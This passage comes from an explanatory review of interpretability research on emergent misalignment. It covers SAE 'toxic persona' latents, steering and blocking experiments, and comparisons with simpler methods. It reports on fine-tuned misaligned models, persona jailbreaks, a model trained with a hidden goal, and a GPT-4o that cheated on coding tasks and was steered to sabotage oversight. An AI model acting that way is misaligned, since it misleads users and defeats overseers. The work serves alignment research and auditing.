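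Arditi and Chen also found that the choice of training data for the SAE may matter. They found substantially fewer latents related to misalignment with an SAE trained only on pre-training text than with their main SAEs, which were trained on a mixture containing about 30% chat data. They are not confident in this comparison, which they made at one layer of one model. OpenAI also trained its SAE only on pre-training text and still found #10, but its dictionary was 16 times as large and it used more than 200 times as much training data, which may have made up for the difference.

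### Steering four open models

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues avoided the problem posed by good advice. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, rather than with the original model, so that any changes caused by the subject would cancel out. They used medical, legal and security advice and four models: the same Llama and Qwen models, plus Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

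Most of the latents whose activations rose had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers selected about 30 per model, mainly ones whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and steered the well-behaved models with each one.

| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
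| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

The latent behind the 62% result responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character, so it closely resembles the toxic persona latent. None of the four models exceeded 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. These results are good evidence that OpenAI's central finding isn't limited to GPT-4o.

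However, only 20% of the selected latents worked, and how much a latent's activation had risen did not predict how well it steered. A rise in activation is useful for narrowing down the candidates, as in OpenAI's procedure, but it does not reliably identify which latents cause misalignment. The descriptions helped more. In three of the models, Vetter's group also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected latents. Three of the four successful Llama latents were already on Arditi and Chen's list, but this overlap isn't independent confirmation because Vetter's group used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had released.

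### Latents that fall during harmful training

Steering could also repair the misaligned models. Turning down one latent in Gemma 2 brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects. But the latents best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it, and the top ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across subjects. Turning up latents whose activation had fallen during the harmful training worked about as well as turning latents down. In the models trained on bad medical advice, turning up a single such latent reduced misalignment from 23% to 2% in Llama and from 28% to 1% in Gemma 2.

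OpenAI had seen the same thing in GPT-4o with the "assistant persona" latent (#-1), the only one of the ten best repairing latents that didn't make the answers less coherent. Seven of the ten relate to answering questions or giving advice and explanations. The web texts that most activate #-1 are instructional, in a tone that reminded OpenAI's researchers of ChatGPT. When they turned it down, GPT-4o's answers became "creative, abstract, and whimsical" rather than malicious. Losing this latent isn't enough to make a model misaligned, perhaps because weakening the usual character doesn't determine which other character replaces it.

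### Web documents and model-written answers

If the persona explanation is right, models learn these characters from their pre-training text. To find out what kind of text is involved, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents. They used these documents as a stand-in because the training data of their four models isn't public. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces, many of them from blogs and fan sites. This fits the persona explanation but does not prove it, because a model did not necessarily learn a latent from the texts that activate it.

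The group then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, after adding a suitable user prompt to each and cleaning up the text. This did not produce emergent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they fine-tuned instead on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, with less than 10% incoherence. The subject matter also made a difference, since model-written answers based on random documents led to only 4% in Gemma 3.

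OpenAI's experiments with human-written data are consistent with this. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text has caused emergent misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teach the model a new one, and that model-written answers do this efficiently. They can't tell whether the effect comes from the question-and-answer format or from the way models phrase things.

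### Blocking the latents during training

If a few latents cause emergent misalignment, then preventing them from changing should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, followed a procedure much like OpenAI's, and ended up with 20 latents. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

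$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$ is the square of any increase over the original model for latents that rise in misaligned models, and the square of any decrease for latents that fall. Changes in the other direction are not penalized, so the model can still learn to give bad financial advice as long as it doesn't do so through these latents.

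The penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, although all 20 latents came from the financial model. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give, only about 4% less often than without the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on questions they had not used to choose the latents, which avoids a weakness of the OpenAI study. Penalising random latents, or those whose activations had changed most, had a weaker effect or none.

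When training continued for several more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on a model whose misalignment had returned and found new latents in the same layer that could steer it. The original 20 latents are therefore an important route to misalignment, but with enough training it can also arise through others.

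### Attribution from a single model

OpenAI has since improved on how the paper chose candidate latents. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the latents whose activations rise most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so the original ranking may miss the ones that do. That ranking also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Their method instead uses a single model and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

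The direct way to find out would be to reset one latent's direction to its average value and see how much less probable the answer becomes. With about two million latents, that would take far too long. Dupre la Tour and Mossing approximate the result for latent $i$ at prompt token $t$ as

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, $a_t$ is the model's activations, $\bar{a}$ is their average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which describes how the loss on the answer changes as the activations change. In words, the score is how much a small push along the latent's direction would favour the answer, multiplied by how far above average the activations already are in that direction. A latent scores high if it favours the answer and is also unusually active. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes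 much between the average value and the actual one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the latent's score over the prompt, then subtract its score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt. The subtraction removes whatever the two answers have in common. They then average the difference over many such pairs.

The researchers compared selecting latents by attribution with selecting them by activation difference on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on bad health advice, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

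Steering with one latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either top 100. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because it is most active on heated political argument and the tokens closest to it include "outrage" and "screaming". They don't discuss how it relates to #10, whose closest tokens are more about killing. The toxic persona may therefore be just one of several latents that strongly influence misalignment, and which of them has the largest effect may depend on the model and on how researchers choose their candidates.

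The method ranks the latents using only one model, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing still used a second, well-behaved model to test whether the latents could cause the misbehaviour. They also needed good and bad answers to the same prompts, which an auditor can collect only after deciding what counts as bad.

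## Whether the paper answers the negative results

### A positive update without a measured comparison

At the end of their paper, Wang and colleagues call the work "a positive update for us" on SAEs and similar methods, meaning that it raised their opinion of them. They say the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test by steering and repeatedly found the relevant latents across different experiments. They also say they made progress faster than with simpler ways of finding directions.

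They have some evidence of consistency. They ranked the latents by an average over nine misaligned models, but report that a single misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant ones. They give no such evidence for the claim about speed. The 2025 preprint contains no measured comparison with a simpler method, even in the appendices, so this claim rests on the group's experience. One of the lead authors, Tom Dupré la Tour, also co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on scaling SAEs, so the group knew the tool well. Researchers more used to probes might have had a different experience.

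The main negative results came from the groups led by Smith, Kantamneni and Wu, which each tested SAEs and simpler methods on the same task. The OpenAI group made no such comparison. For example, latent #10 was good at detecting persona jailbreaks, but the group did not train a linear probe on the same prompts, and DeepMind's results suggest that a probe might well have done better. So the paper can't show that the earlier comparisons were wrong, though it could still show that they left out something SAEs are good at.

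### Concepts chosen in advance and concepts discovered

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. In the tasks with negative results, researchers started with a concept they had chosen. For instance, they checked whether a text mentions some topic, or tried to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the tasks where SAEs did well, researchers had to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it writes a rhyming couplet. In the couplet task, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a latent for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model finished the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance.

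A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. The toxic persona was unknown in this sense. Anyone can imagine a malicious character, but it wasn't obvious that such a character would connect insecure code with a wish to enslave humans.

Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs would be better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts it at a disadvantage in detection. But an SAE provides thousands or even millions of candidate concepts, while a probe can't provide a list of candidates. Errors also matter less in discovery, because a latent that misses half the cases of a concept can still suggest the right idea, which researchers can then check by other means.

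The distinction fits the results well, though Peng's group drew it after most of those results were known. One of their two main examples of success, the headline study, is their own earlier work. They don't cite the OpenAI paper, so it is a useful test of their argument. They also acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

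Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already said much the same in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He called SAEs "a fairly useful tool" that had received too much of the field's attention. He said he had written the March post slightly provocatively to help shift that attention, and that people often misread it as saying SAEs don't work.

One of Nanda's favourite successes is an auditing game run by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams, only some of which could use an SAE, to find it. Most of the teams succeeded. According to Nanda, a team with an SAE won so decisively that its one member in New York had finished before its members on the Pacific coast started work. Those members formed a separate team, which did less well. Unlike the OpenAI researchers, these teams did not know what they were looking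 for. But a contest between a few teams can't show how much of the win was due to the SAE rather than the people using it.

In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect. He said they had done worse than steering vectors and linear probes at detecting or manipulating a concept researchers already had in mind.

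Some cases fall between the two kinds because a researcher can name a concept but has no clean examples of it. Nanda's example in the interview is deception. Many answers in a dataset labeled deceptive might be honest mistakes, and an SAE might reveal this. Marks has argued that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where data can't isolate the concept, so he puts less weight than Nanda on finding the unexpected.

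### How much the OpenAI group had left to discover

The OpenAI group was doing discovery in Peng's sense when it ranked the latents and read the texts that activate them, because this produced a description, a toxic character, that the group hadn't supplied. It then used the latent for steering and detection, tasks for which simpler tools are competitive. In the monitoring study by Nghiem and colleagues, for instance, directions found without an SAE gave better early warning than SAE latents did.

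Steering also helped OpenAI's group decide which latents to read closely, and later work suggests that this was wise. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) trained 90 SAEs on three small models and compared how interpretable each SAE was with how well its latents steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so if two SAEs were picked at random, the more interpretable one would be better at steering only about 65% of the time. When they selected latents by how much each one changed the model's next-token predictions, steering scores rose by 53% over the best earlier selection method of that type. A latent that is easy to describe may therefore have little effect on behaviour, and OpenAI avoided relying on descriptions by trying 1,000 latents.

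Wang and colleagues had much less to discover than the teams in the auditing game, and they call their study "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew about the misbehaviour from Betley's work, which also supplied the test questions. It was easy to reproduce, and a model could grade it. They also had copies of the model from before and after a short fine-tuning run on narrow data, so they could expect misalignment to be one of the most prominent changes.

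Ordinary training is longer and more varied, and it may change the model so much that a standard SAE no longer suits the model both before and after. For such cases the group suggests crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary shared by two models (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026).

So the OpenAI group found an explanation for a behaviour that was already known. Their partial reply is the ranking based only on the fine-tuning data, which put the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents in the top 100. Of the other six, four ranked between 316th and 795th, and the latents for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative were outside the top 1,000. An auditor who read the top 100 would still have had to work out which latents mattered. The ranking also averages over nine misaligned models, whereas an auditor may have only one suspect model.

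The researchers also applied their method to the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but had scored 0% on the main test. Of the latents they tried, one for descriptions of crimes was the best at making GPT-4o sabotage oversight. This shows that the method can find causes of less obvious misbehaviour. But the researchers again used tests that elicited the misbehaviour, this time to choose the latents as well as to steer with them.

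The "bad boy" persona in o3-mini's written reasoning was also a clue to the persona explanation, and it was easier to find because anyone could read it without an SAE. It was a weaker clue, since it didn't show that a persona caused the misbehaviour, and GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way. Still, it might have led a researcher to test for a malicious persona directly.

### Similar directions found by subtraction

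Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment without an SAE, in work from about the same time as OpenAI's. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed the difference-in-means vector between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This closely matches OpenAI's main steering result. The same method also gave vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

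Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, rely on a similar subtraction. The researchers name a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and compare the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't.

The most thorough controls come from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026), which studied one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system message that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a message that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. From many such differences, he extracted four directions for each of four subjects.

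The four-dimensional spaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random spaces. This suggests that the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whether the subject is code or sport.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, and adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. These results are good reasons to think that the persona explanation is right and that the relevant directions can be found without an SAE.

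However, Nadaf had to choose the contrast between reckless and careful speakers, and did so a year after OpenAI published its persona explanation. Soligo's method doesn't require anyone to guess a persona, but it does require answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned, and it combines whatever differs between the two groups into one vector. OpenAI's SAE found several directions without anyone naming a trait, and each came with texts that helped the researchers interpret it. The sarcasm latents perhaps show this benefit better than latent #10. A researcher who saw a model praise enslavement would probably think of testing a direction for evil, but would be less likely to think of testing one for mock yoga instructions.

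Separate directions may also allow more precise interventions. Nadaf's method prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on SAE latents left the narrow behaviour almost intact. The two studies used different models and different ways of blocking the directions, so this is only weak evidence that the SAE made the difference.

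The main disadvantage of SAEs is that training them takes a lot of computing power and storage, whereas a difference-in-means vector requires only some suitable pairs of answers or prompts and the model's activations on them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that a set of SAEs his team released for Gemma 2 took about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3. But researchers can reuse an SAE once they have it, as OpenAI did in its December 2025 study of the "assistant persona" latent. This may also explain some of the speed the OpenAI group reported, because looking up latents in an existing SAE is quick, while each new difference-in-means vector needs new contrasting examples.

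### SAEs against a language model that compares answers

If SAEs are good at discovery, they should beat simpler methods on tasks where nobody specifies the concept to look for. Two studies, both co-written by Nanda, tested this by looking for differences between models' answers. The simple method is to show a language model pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask how they differ, and group the differences that keep coming up. The SAE method is to run the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and look for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

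In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the SAE did better than the language-model method. It identified larger differences on average, and the language-model method used two to eight times as many tokens. For example, the SAE showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and found the two about equal. They also measured success differently. For each proposed difference $h$, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice", a judge model looked at $n$ new pairs of answers. Its verdict $J_i$ on pair $i$ was 1 if the difference appeared in the predicted direction, −1 if it appeared in the opposite direction, and 0 if it didn't appear. The frequency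 and accuracy of $h$ are then

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}$$

The average verdict is $f(2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1)$, where $f$ is the fraction of pairs in which a difference appears and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of those pairs in which it goes the predicted way. Because the score combines the two, a difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always goes the predicted way scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair but goes the predicted way only 55% of the time. For this reason, Kempf and colleagues object to the kind of score that Jiang's group used.

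One of their tests is close to OpenAI's problem. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy that became emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, using 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts to generate hypotheses and 500 others to check them. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language model described it plainly as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the SAE method described advice "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". The harmful-advice hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, or about 17 of the 500.

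Only the language-model method detected that the misaligned model made up facts and gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method found more of the financial detail, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies. Across all the experiments, the SAE tended to identify particular words or formatting, while the language model described the behaviour more generally.

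The SAE's description may be indirect partly because of its dictionary. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire, which had removed many harmful latents before releasing it. Kempf's group adapted Jiang's procedure, and if they kept the same SAE, it may have lacked the latents that would have described the misalignment best.

These results weaken the general claim that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, since a language model that reads answers can do about as well without one. They don't directly test OpenAI's method, which compared the two models' own activations and then steered with the latents. That difference could matter, because in another of Kempf's experiments neither method detected that a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume its users were female. The assumption never became explicit in the answers the researchers collected. They think access to the model's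 internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not try this.
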